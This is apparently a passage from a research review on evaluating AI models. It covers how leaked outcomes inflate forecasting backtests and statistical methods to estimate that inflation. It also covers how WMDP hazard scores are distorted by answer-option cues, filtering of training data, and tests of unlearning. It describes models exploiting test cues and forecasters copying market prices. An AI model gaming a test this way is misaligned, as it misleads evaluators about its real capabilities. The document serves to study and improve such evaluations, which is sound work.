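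A search engine's ranking can also leak later information, because it orders old pages using more recent data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, and pages about US politics ranked high, although the date had no strong political meaning until January 2021. Even if every page was written before the cutoff date, a forecaster can infer from the selection that something happened.

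One remedy is to have a model discard pages that contain later information. The model will miss some, and Paleka and colleagues note that discarding an updated article also discards its original version, which might have misled a forecaster without later knowledge. It is safer to search only sources with reliable dates, or a frozen copy of the web from the time. Using today's Google to rank pages in a frozen collection still lets in later knowledge. Simple word matching or an older ranking model avoids this but gives worse results. Ye and colleagues use a frozen collection of public Reddit posts, let the model read only those from before a chosen date, and compare its forecast with the price on the prediction market Polymarket at that moment.

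None of this removes outcomes from the model itself. Telling a model to forget them is unreliable, so careful researchers use events from after the training cutoff, but the published cutoff is approximate. Paleka and colleagues warn that it may cover only the main training text, while the developer also trains on user preferences collected later. The standing instructions of Anthropic's Claude app also reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Using events from at least a few months after the cutoff helps, and using only events after the model's release is safer. Either way, each new model makes more of the old questions unusable, so researchers may want to keep them and correct the score instead.

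### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie show that models that don't rely on remembered answers also fail this check.

They used 1,646 yes-or-no questions from the archive of ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes many of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each question, the archive has a crowd forecast $c_0$ from before the outcome. With $P$ as the model's forecast and $Y$ as the outcome, the score is

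$$s = (c_0 - Y)^2 - (P - Y)^2,$$

the amount by which the model's Brier score beats the crowd's. If the crowd gave 0.7, the model gave 0.8 and the event happened, $s$ is $0.09 - 0.04 = 0.05$.

Zhang and Stadie tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3 only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median date, and four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would normally interpret this gap as leakage.

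Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model's training data contain a lot of information about the weeks just before its cutoff, such as who is leading in the polls, and this information becomes less useful as time passes. MiniMax-M3, the one model without a significant gap, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When they restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

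They also take this as support for the documented cutoffs, but the support is weak. If GPT-5's training data had run a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, the leaked outcomes would all have come long before March 2026, and the gap would have disappeared too. Recency is still the simpler explanation for four models from different developers, and the argument against the check doesn't depend on it.

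That argument is a theorem. Let $g$ be the number of days from the cutoff to the outcome, negative for outcomes before the cutoff, and let $m(g)$ be the model's average Brier score for questions at that distance. Then

$$m(g) = m_0(g) - L(g),$$

where $m_0$ is the honest loss, meaning the score the model would get from legitimate information alone, and $L$ is the reduction due to leaked outcomes. After the cutoff $L$ is zero, because a model cannot remember what has not happened yet. Before the cutoff, Zhang and Stadie assume that $L$ is zero or positive. The inflation $B$ is the average of $L$ over the questions from before the cutoff. They place no restriction on how $m_0$ changes with time, since recency could give it almost any shape.

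After the cutoff, the honest loss is visible because $m$ and $m_0$ are equal. Before it, only the difference between $m_0$ and $L$ is visible. An average loss of 0.12 could come from an honest loss of 0.12 without any leakage, or from an honest loss of 0.20 with 0.08 of leakage. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so the data establish only that

$$0 \le B \le 1 - \bar{m},$$

where $\bar{m}$ is the average loss before the cutoff. Every value in this range fits the scores equally well. Here it runs from 0 to 0.88, and scoring more questions would measure the 0.12 more precisely without narrowing the range. A tester could add the reasonable assumption that the honest model would do no worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. The range would still run from 0 to 0.13, so the possible correction would be as large as the score itself.

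Similar scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. The later questions might be easier, so that without leakage the model's average loss would be 0.15 on them and 0.20 on the earlier ones. If leakage then lowered the loss on the earlier questions by 0.05, the two averages would be equal.

### How much a partial memory adds

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast $P_{\text{hon}}$ and the outcome:

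$$P = (1 - w)P_{\text{hon}} + wY.$$

The weight $w$ is 0 if the model uses nothing it remembers and 1 if it simply reports the outcome. Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives

$$P - Y = (1 - w)(P_{\text{hon}} - Y),$$

so memory shrinks the error by the factor $1 - w$. The Brier score squares the error. With $b_0 = (P_{\text{hon}} - Y)^2$ as the honest Brier score, the model now gets $(1 - w)^2 b_0$, and the improvement is

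$$b_0 - (1 - w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2 - w).$$

Suppose a model would forecast 0.6 without any memory of the outcome, the event happens, and the weight $w$ on the remembered outcome is 0.5. The forecast moves halfway to the outcome, to 0.8, and the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.04. Perfect memory ($w = 1$) would reduce the score to zero, so a weight of 0.5 produces 75% of the maximum improvement. A weight of 0.3 produces 51%.

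The factor $b_0$ matters as much. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event happened, even perfect memory improves the score by only 0.01. If the honest forecast was 0.2, perfect memory improves it by 0.64, and even a faint memory with $w$ at 0.3 improves it by 0.33. The number of outcomes a model remembers is therefore a poor measure of the inflation, because remembering a few surprising outcomes can improve the score more than remembering a hundred expected ones.

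The formula leaves out misleading memories, such as a false early report of a result. The extra gain from partial memory also comes from squaring the error, so it does not occur on tests that mark answers right or wrong. On those tests, if a model has probability $p_0$ of solving a problem without memory and probability $w$ of reproducing a memorized solution, memory raises its expected score by $w(1 - p_0)$, which is proportional to $w$.

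### Two ways to estimate the inflation

The theorem shows that a tester cannot estimate the inflation from the backtest alone. Zhang and Stadie suggest also using either a known cutoff date or a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

The first method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, measures the jump in the loss at the model's cutoff. The knowledge a model uses to infer outcomes should fade gradually, so a model that relied only on inference should do about equally well on events from the week before its cutoff and the week after. Memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If the average loss is 0.14 just before that date and 0.19 just after, the estimated leakage at the boundary is 0.05.

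Measuring the jump in loss at the cutoff requires an accurate cutoff date and enough questions on both sides. The jump can shrink because training data thin out just before a cutoff, so the model may remember few outcomes from then. It can also shrink because some outcomes just after the cutoff were practically certain beforehand, such as an election with decisive polls, which lowers the loss on that side. A small jump therefore doesn't rule out more leakage further back. To correct the score for the whole backtest, the tester must also assume how the trend after the cutoff extends backwards. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on coding problems, the implied correction for one model ranged from −0.105 to +0.172, depending on the curve and the period they used.

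The second method, difference-in-differences, uses a clean control model to estimate recency. Suppose the audited model's loss rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it. A control whose training ended before all of the questions goes from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same ones. The control cannot have remembered any outcomes, so its rise of 0.04 must come from recency or from harder questions. If the audited model would honestly have worsened by the same amount, the remaining 0.04 of its 0.08 rise is inflation:

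$$B = (0.20 - 0.12) - (0.22 - 0.18) = 0.04.$$

Its adjusted loss before the cutoff is then $0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16$. The control can be a worse forecaster throughout, because the adjustment uses only changes in loss.

The assumption of equal honest change is hard to satisfy. A control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge might score 0.24 in both periods, and the estimate would double to 0.08. Even a strong control has to finish training before the first question, so its knowledge is already somewhat stale when the test begins. That knowledge may then decline more slowly than the audited model's, which would also exaggerate the leakage. A control that declines faster than the audited model would hide leakage. Testers can check the assumption by comparing the two models' trends on questions from after both cutoffs. They can also repeat the analysis at dates when no model's training ended,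 where the estimate should be near zero.

Zhang and Stadie tried a third method, in which they reworded each question several times and looked for a statistical relation between the averaged forecasts and their errors. This method can detect partial memory but not measure it, and it cannot detect perfect memory. On real data, its result depended on how they corrected the model's overconfidence, so they treat the method as secondary.

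### Testing the estimators on planted outcomes

To check the methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in news-style documents about forecasting questions with outcomes from before April 2026, a made-up cutoff. One copy read documents that stated the outcomes, while the other read the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that it gained the same background knowledge. They tested both copies on 988 questions that the base model could not already answer confidently, and randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents.

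The twin that had read the outcomes beat the other on the Brier score by about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With no documents, the difference was −0.003, which is consistent with zero. Background knowledge also helped the twin without the outcomes, which beat the untrained base model by 0.036 on questions whose topics the documents covered. The planted outcomes added less, 0.024 on average across the 988 questions, so legitimate recent knowledge can improve a score as much as leakage does.

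The formula for partial memory worked less well than it first appears to. Zhang and Stadie estimated $w$ from how far the forecasts had moved towards the outcomes, then used it to predict the gain for easy and hard questions. The table shows the results for questions with 64 documents, sorted in two ways.

| Third of the questions | By the clean twin's error: observed | Predicted | By the crowd's uncertainty: observed | Predicted |
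|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Highest | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.053 | 0.127 |

When the questions are sorted by the clean twin's error, the gain rises steeply with difficulty, as the formula predicts, though less than predicted on the hardest questions. But sorting this way helps to produce the pattern, because almost any other model would do better on questions where the clean twin happened to do badly. Zhang and Stadie acknowledge this risk and also sort the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The rise then disappears, and the most uncertain third shows the smallest gain, though they consider their conclusion unchanged. The formula still holds for any single forecast, but in this experiment the model seems to have used less of what it had read on the hardest questions.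 A tester therefore can't assume that the inflation is concentrated where the crowd was unsure.

The boundary method located the leak correctly. Within 90 days of the made-up cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the twin trained on the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. At a date 120 days earlier, it was −0.014. Yet 0.052 is about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the twin towards "no" on every question. This bias did little harm before the cutoff, where "no" was usually right, but made the twin's forecasts worse afterwards, which widened the jump. Zhang and Stadie therefore interpret a jump as the total effect of contamination at the boundary and advise against treating it as the inflation per question. The bias may have been exaggerated because the planted documents shared a single style and were used in one short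 training run, so the factor of two need not apply to other models.

### Results for frontier models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both methods to models whose training data only their developers have seen. For the first four rows of the table, they looked for a jump at each model's cutoff, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls because neither has a cutoff at those dates. For the other five, they compared scores before and after July 2025 with those of GPT-5, whose training ended before any of the questions. The detection limit is the smallest effect that the test has an 80% chance of finding.

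| Model | Method | Estimated inflation | 95% interval | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Clean control | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Clean control | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 | 0.047 |
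| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Clean control | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Clean control | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Clean control | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 | 0.046 |

No adjusted estimate is significantly above zero, and two are significantly below it, probably because GPT-5 declined faster than those two models did. Before the adjustment, all five models in the lower half had done better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.060. As expected, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a control chosen to be a poor match, raised the estimate for Qwen3.5-35B from 0.020 to 0.055.

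These results do not rule out that memory inflated the models' scores. The planted outcomes inflated the twin's score by 0.024 on average, and every detection limit in the table is nearly double that or higher, so the tests could miss an effect of that size. Qwen3.5-35B's developer gives only the year 2026 as its cutoff, so July 2025 probably falls inside the model's training period. If the model remembers outcomes from before and after that date equally well, the comparison would not detect any inflation.

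The one positive result came from a better reference, ForecastBench's archive of live forecasts. Models submitted these forecasts before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with the archived forecasts of two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, on the same questions. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

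The drop also behaves as expected from a real cutoff. If the only true cutoff is December 1, an analyst who wrongly assumes one 30 days later should find a jump of 0.036, and the result was 0.037. For an assumed cutoff 60 days later, the prediction was 0.007 and the result was 0.005. Moving the assumed cutoff earlier gave less clear results, but those tests had as few as 18 questions before the assumed date.

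This estimate calls for caution because only 60 questions came before the actual cutoff, against 339 after it. The same kind of analysis produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no training ended, so its real margin of error is wider than the interval. The comparison with the other controls gave only 0.034, but those controls were trained until January 2026 and may remember the same outcomes, which would make the comparison understate the leakage. GPT-5.5 probably did remember outcomes from shortly before its cutoff. The size of the effect is much less certain, and given what happened with the twins, it would be a mistake to subtract 0.078 from its backtest score.

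Most of the results were null, so Zhang and Stadie also needed to show that the method can detect leakage where other evidence already points to it. They tested two 2024 models with documented contamination on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,055 programming problems labeled with their contest dates. GPT-4o's success rate fell 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' around its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more around its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant change at any other date tested. When the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's result held up, but Claude's became marginal.

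Extending the test to four models with cutoffs later in 2024 gave no clear evidence that they remembered solutions. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, significantly below zero, because the controls improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems. Memory of solutions would not produce that result, so the assumption that GPT-5's and the controls' scores would change equally without memory must have failed in this case.

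### Forecasting questions that are still open

A live test needs no correction for leaked outcomes, because the forecasts are made before the outcomes exist. This matters most when the difference between two forecasters is small. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). The system's developers measured leakage in 1.65% of its search results. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, pages that gave the answer improved the Brier score by 0.115 compared with no search. If leaked pages helped this system as much, answers to fewer than 3% of the questions would account for its whole 0.003 lead. Its developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, but say this is too few to distinguish the system from the market consensus.

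Li and colleagues observe that recent benchmarks have moved towards live questions. Some ForecastBench questions concern time series such as economic data and share prices, and others come from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on the market questions.

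The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the first group of superforecasters and the newest models have no questions in common, so the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline has not been updated while AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in the fall of 2026.

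Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far from significant ($p = 0.935$). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Less than two weeks before these results came out, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The Metaculus results are more consistent with AI forecasters equalling top human performance than beating it.

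Even in live tests, a forecaster can score well without forecasting skill by copying other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can match the human crowd by finding the current market price and repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment, for people as well as for AI. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster the market price and scoring only the improvement on it.

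The main drawback of a live test is how long it takes. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, or after about ten days on a preliminary one based only on the time-series questions. Questions about the next decade can't all be scored until the decade ends. A developer also can't rerun a live test on a new version of its system, because by then the outcomes are known.

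Luck is also harder to remove. Many outcomes in the same few months depend on one event, such as a presidential election, so a forecaster that bets everything on the right winner can outscore a more careful one. With hundreds of entrants, somebody will probably have made the lucky bet. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, which in a live test means waiting for another set of outcomes each time.

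Developers can have each version of a system forecast a fixed set of open questions and save the answers. Because those forecasts can't draw on memory of the outcomes, they can serve as a reference for backtests of the next version. The archived forecasts on ForecastBench served this purpose in the test of GPT-5.5, although people had submitted them to a live competition without intending to build a control.

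## Assessing dangerous knowledge

A hazard score is the share of questions on a dangerous subject that a model answers correctly. Developers and governments use these scores to decide whether a model needs closer testing or stronger safeguards, and to check whether its developer succeeded in keeping dangerous knowledge out of it.

A model that correctly infers a dangerous fact poses as much risk as one that remembers it. The difference matters when deciding what to remove from training data, because removing documents keeps a model from memorizing the facts they state, but the model may still infer those facts from what remains. A correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of hazard if the model picked it from cues in the options, since an attacker wouldn't have a list of answers to choose from.

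### What WMDP measures

Researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote its multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts asked about closely related knowledge, such as a harmless precursor of something hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 1,520 questions in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, but the public version has 1,273, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models.

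The usual scoring method takes the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can't lower its score by declining to answer. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They suggest following a high score with further tests, such as having biosecurity experts try to get harmful help from the model.

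They also warn that a model that has memorized key concepts may do as well on a question as one that understands them. Memorization may especially affect the biology part, because many of its questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the training data. One remedy they propose is to write questions from papers published after a model's training cutoff. That would rule out recall of those papers, but the score would measure only what the model can infer or guess.

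Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a fair substitute for more dangerous ones by testing two models on 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers tried to remove the knowledge. This supports the substitution, but both sets were written through the same process. If their answer options share the same cues, that would partly explain why the scores agree.

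### What the answer options give away

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. Question writers probably take more care to make the right answer complete and precise, which makes it longer.

This changes what an ordinary score means. Suppose a model scores 50%. With a guessing floor of 25%, the correction for guessing gives

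$$r = \frac{0.50 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.33,$$

so the model knows about a third of the answers. With a floor of 46%, it gives

$$r = \frac{0.50 - 0.46}{1 - 0.46} = 0.07,$$

or about 7%.

The second figure assumes the extreme case, in which the model picks the longest option every time it lacks the answer. Length may barely affect a small model's choices and may sway a better model only some of the time. If the model picked the longest option in half of these cases and chose at random in the rest, the floor would be 35.5% and the estimate 22%.

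The choice of floor matters less for a model with a high score. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions in 2024, which becomes 75% after adjusting for the lower floor and 66% after adjusting for the higher one. The choice matters most for small models and for models whose developers have tried to remove knowledge, because their scores are close to the floor.

Length is also only one cue. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the options without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%. Using those scores as the floor would be too harsh, because it would imply that a model scoring 50% knows nothing, when the larger models may have used real knowledge of biology to choose among the options. Models also differ in how well they exploit the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above random guessing from the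 options alone, the most of any reasoning model it tested. Testers should therefore measure the floor separately for each model.

### Two ways to repair the test

O'Brien and colleagues first removed the WMDP questions that were easiest to answer from the options alone. They showed Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B only the answer options, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the test, because its stated cutoff is a few months before WMDP came out. Removing the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly left 868.

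If the three models' successes had been independent, all three would have answered only about 179 of the same questions correctly, so they must rely on similar cues or similar knowledge. Calculated from their totals, their scores from the options alone on the 868 remaining questions are 34%, 29% and 27%, close to chance. Other models would probably score higher, because the researchers removed exactly the questions that all three of these models had solved.

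The other repair takes the options out of the prompt. The researchers present the question with one answer at a time and measure how probable the model finds that answer. For an answer $a$ made up of $k$ tokens, the score is the average

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k} \log P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question. Taking the average keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This doesn't work for questions that require seeing all the options, such as those with "All of the above", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

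A model scored this way cannot compare the options, which removes many cues but also makes the test harder. A model may know a fact and still assign a low probability to the official wording of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the 868 questions and 46.3% with each answer scored separately. Some of that drop comes from losing cues and some may come from the harder format, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

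### Models trained with and without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which allows the comparison of twin models described earlier. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

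| Questions | Number | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Solved from the options by all three models | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The rest | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Each answer scored separately | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

When each answer is scored separately, the filtered models score at chance or within sampling error of it. On the 868 questions, they still score 9 to 10 points above chance. Given only the answer options, the best of the three larger models also scored about 9 points above chance, but the other two scored only about 4 and 2 points above. Cues may therefore explain part of the filtered models' remaining score, and the rest may come from biology that the filter left in.

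The filtered models also provide a measured floor for the full test, 39.9%. With that floor, the unfiltered model's 52.8% implies that it had stored about 21% of the answers. The estimate would be 37% with a floor of 25%, and 13% with a floor of 46%. The measured floor is better than either, but it has errors too. If the filter missed some relevant documents, the filtered model has still stored part of the material, and 21% is too low. If the filter also removed harmless biology that helps a model make good guesses, 21% is too high. The list of terms is broad. In a test on labeled documents that included web pages, it caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject.

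On four general tests, the filtered models averaged 55.5% and 57.9%, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered one, so general weakness doesn't explain their lower scores. The researchers also trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice items, after removing any that contained listed terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions and the gap stayed the same, so a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the lower scores either.

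### Why false documents sometimes raised scores

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their filtered models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on the target subject in two ways. One version contained errors a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text radically and filled it with school-level cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the final stage of training.

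The researchers expected training on the false documents to push scores below those of filtering alone, but it often raised them. False statements can't teach a model true facts, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the questions. This resembles the FictionalQA result, in which training on invented events improved answers about other invented events that the model had never read about.

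Other explanations are possible. A language model told to falsify a paper may leave many of its true statements unchanged, in which case the documents would have taught some real facts. The researchers also suspect that rewriting each paper separately failed to teach the models a consistent set of falsehoods. A model trained on errors that contradict each other is unlikely to learn any one of them in place of the right answer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* describes earlier findings that models learn more from sources whose claims fit the rest of their training data, which would also make scattered errors harder to learn.

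A rise in a hazard score after training on biology text is not enough to show that a model has learned hazardous facts. The model should also do better on questions where each answer is scored separately, or on open-ended questions.

### When solving from the options takes knowledge

Removing every question that models can answer from the options alone may go too far. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model could choose the soda can for two reasons. It might notice that soda is the only drink on the list, which requires no relevant knowledge. Or it might realize that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer correctly.

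The toolkit tries to separate these cases by having models answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. Another model judges whether the guess matches the real question in meaning. If it does, answering without seeing the question is less of a problem, because the model has in effect answered the question as intended. This check is sensible, but a model could also choose an option by a surface cue and work out the question afterwards.

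The filtering results offer independent evidence about the 405 removed questions. Removing biology documents from the training data with the strong filter lowered the score on these questions from 73% to 49%, halving the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The effect on the other 868 questions was almost the same. Filtering should hardly have affected the 405 questions if they could be solved only by noticing length or an odd option. They therefore seem to depend on the filtered text about as much as the rest do.

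However, that dependence may not reflect knowledge of the facts. If false biology documents can make a model better at exploiting cues, removing true ones may make it worse. A tester could check this by having both models answer the 405 questions without the answer options. If the unfiltered model keeps its lead, the questions measure knowledge, and dropping them discards useful evidence.

Which explanation is right matters less when assessing risk. An attacker would usually need the model to produce the answer, so open-ended questions better reflect the actual danger.

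### Inferring what the developer removed

Filtering can remove a fact from the training text and still fail if the model can work the fact out from the rest. *Connecting the Dots* is the best-known demonstration of this, though its subject is harmless. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances between known cities and hidden ones, which were identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden one. When asked afterwards what "City 50337" was, the models gave the right name, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average.

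In these experiments, showing a model the remaining documents and asking what follows from them would have misled a developer looking for such hidden implications. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked worse than training on them, at least when the model could not write out its reasoning. The researchers did not test prompts with written reasoning, which might have worked better.

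The demonstration is far from realistic. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, all about distances or directions, whereas the clues to a withheld scientific fact would be fewer and scattered among unrelated text. The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to what current models can infer.

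The same ability may also produce errors. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five models on new facts and concluded that a single mechanism, associating things that occur together, explains both correct and false inferences. For example, if the training text mentions several people who live in Paris and speak French, a model that then learns that Anna lives in Paris may infer that she speaks French, which is reasonable. But if several people from Lyon happen to own parrots, the model may infer just as readily that the next person from Lyon owns one.

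When asked about a withheld fact, a model may infer a wrong answer and state it confidently. Such an answer is less useful to an attacker who cannot check it, so a tester who looks only at whether the model attempts an answer would overstate the danger.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on filtering at a finer scale. Rathi and Radford removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, because a document that is otherwise harmless can contain fragments of the unwanted subject. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from short French phrases in its English training text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field.

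Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. The one trained with the strictest version of token filtering did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the ratio was about 1/30. On two multiple-choice tests based on medical examinations, the filtered models scored around chance. Their training data still included plenty of biology, so they evidently could not infer much medicine from it.

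This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a frontier model would also fail, because a model with 1.8 billion parameters is weak at combining facts in any case. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford increased the size of their models, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, which isn't the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Some passages that improve the model may not mention medicine at all.

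Glarou and Jaggi (2026) argue in *DETER* that any filter only estimates what a model will learn from the text it leaves in. They therefore train on filtered text but interrupt the training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model with about 1 billion parameters up to an unfiltered model's performance on such text, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering.

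The method makes medical knowledge harder to acquire, which may be what a developer wants. But it also makes a knowledge score harder to interpret, because the training directly penalizes good predictions about the subject. A low score may mean the model cannot infer the facts, or that it has learned to predict badly whenever the subject comes up. A filtered model without this extra training gives a cleaner estimate of what a model can infer.

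### Testing whether a fact is really gone

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Inference creates two problems for this approach. The first is that deleting a fact achieves little if the model can rebuild it from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Concluding that it is a volcano would be a very good guess, though the deduction isn't quite sound because meteorites also form craters.

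*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this into a definition. Let $K$ be everything the model knew, $U$ the facts that the method removed, and $R$ a set of rules for deducing one fact from another. The method has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R),$$

where $\Omega$ stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. For example, removing the fact that Ben is Carla's father is not enough if the model still knows that Carla is Ben's daughter. The definition depends on the chosen rules, so it covers strict deductions better than guesses based on probability. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) notes that common unlearning benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE still overlook whether related knowledge can rebuild a removed fact.

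The second problem is that testers can mistake inference for memory. Unlearning may make a fact hard to retrieve without removing it, so a tester can retrain the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and see whether others come back. If they do, the model must still have held them, provided that the retraining facts didn't reveal them. For example, a model retrained on "Carla is Ben's daughter" can infer who Carla's father is, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it remembered. A better test would retrain the model on the year of a battle and ask for the year of an unrelated scientific discovery, because knowing one doesn't help with the other.

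*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests unlearning by retraining the model on one group of facts and testing it on another group that nobody could guess from the first. The groups must also not share surface cues to the right answers. If the right answers in both groups tend to be the longest, retraining can teach the model to choose long answers, and the tester would mistake this for recovered knowledge. To measure this effect, the tester could give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts.

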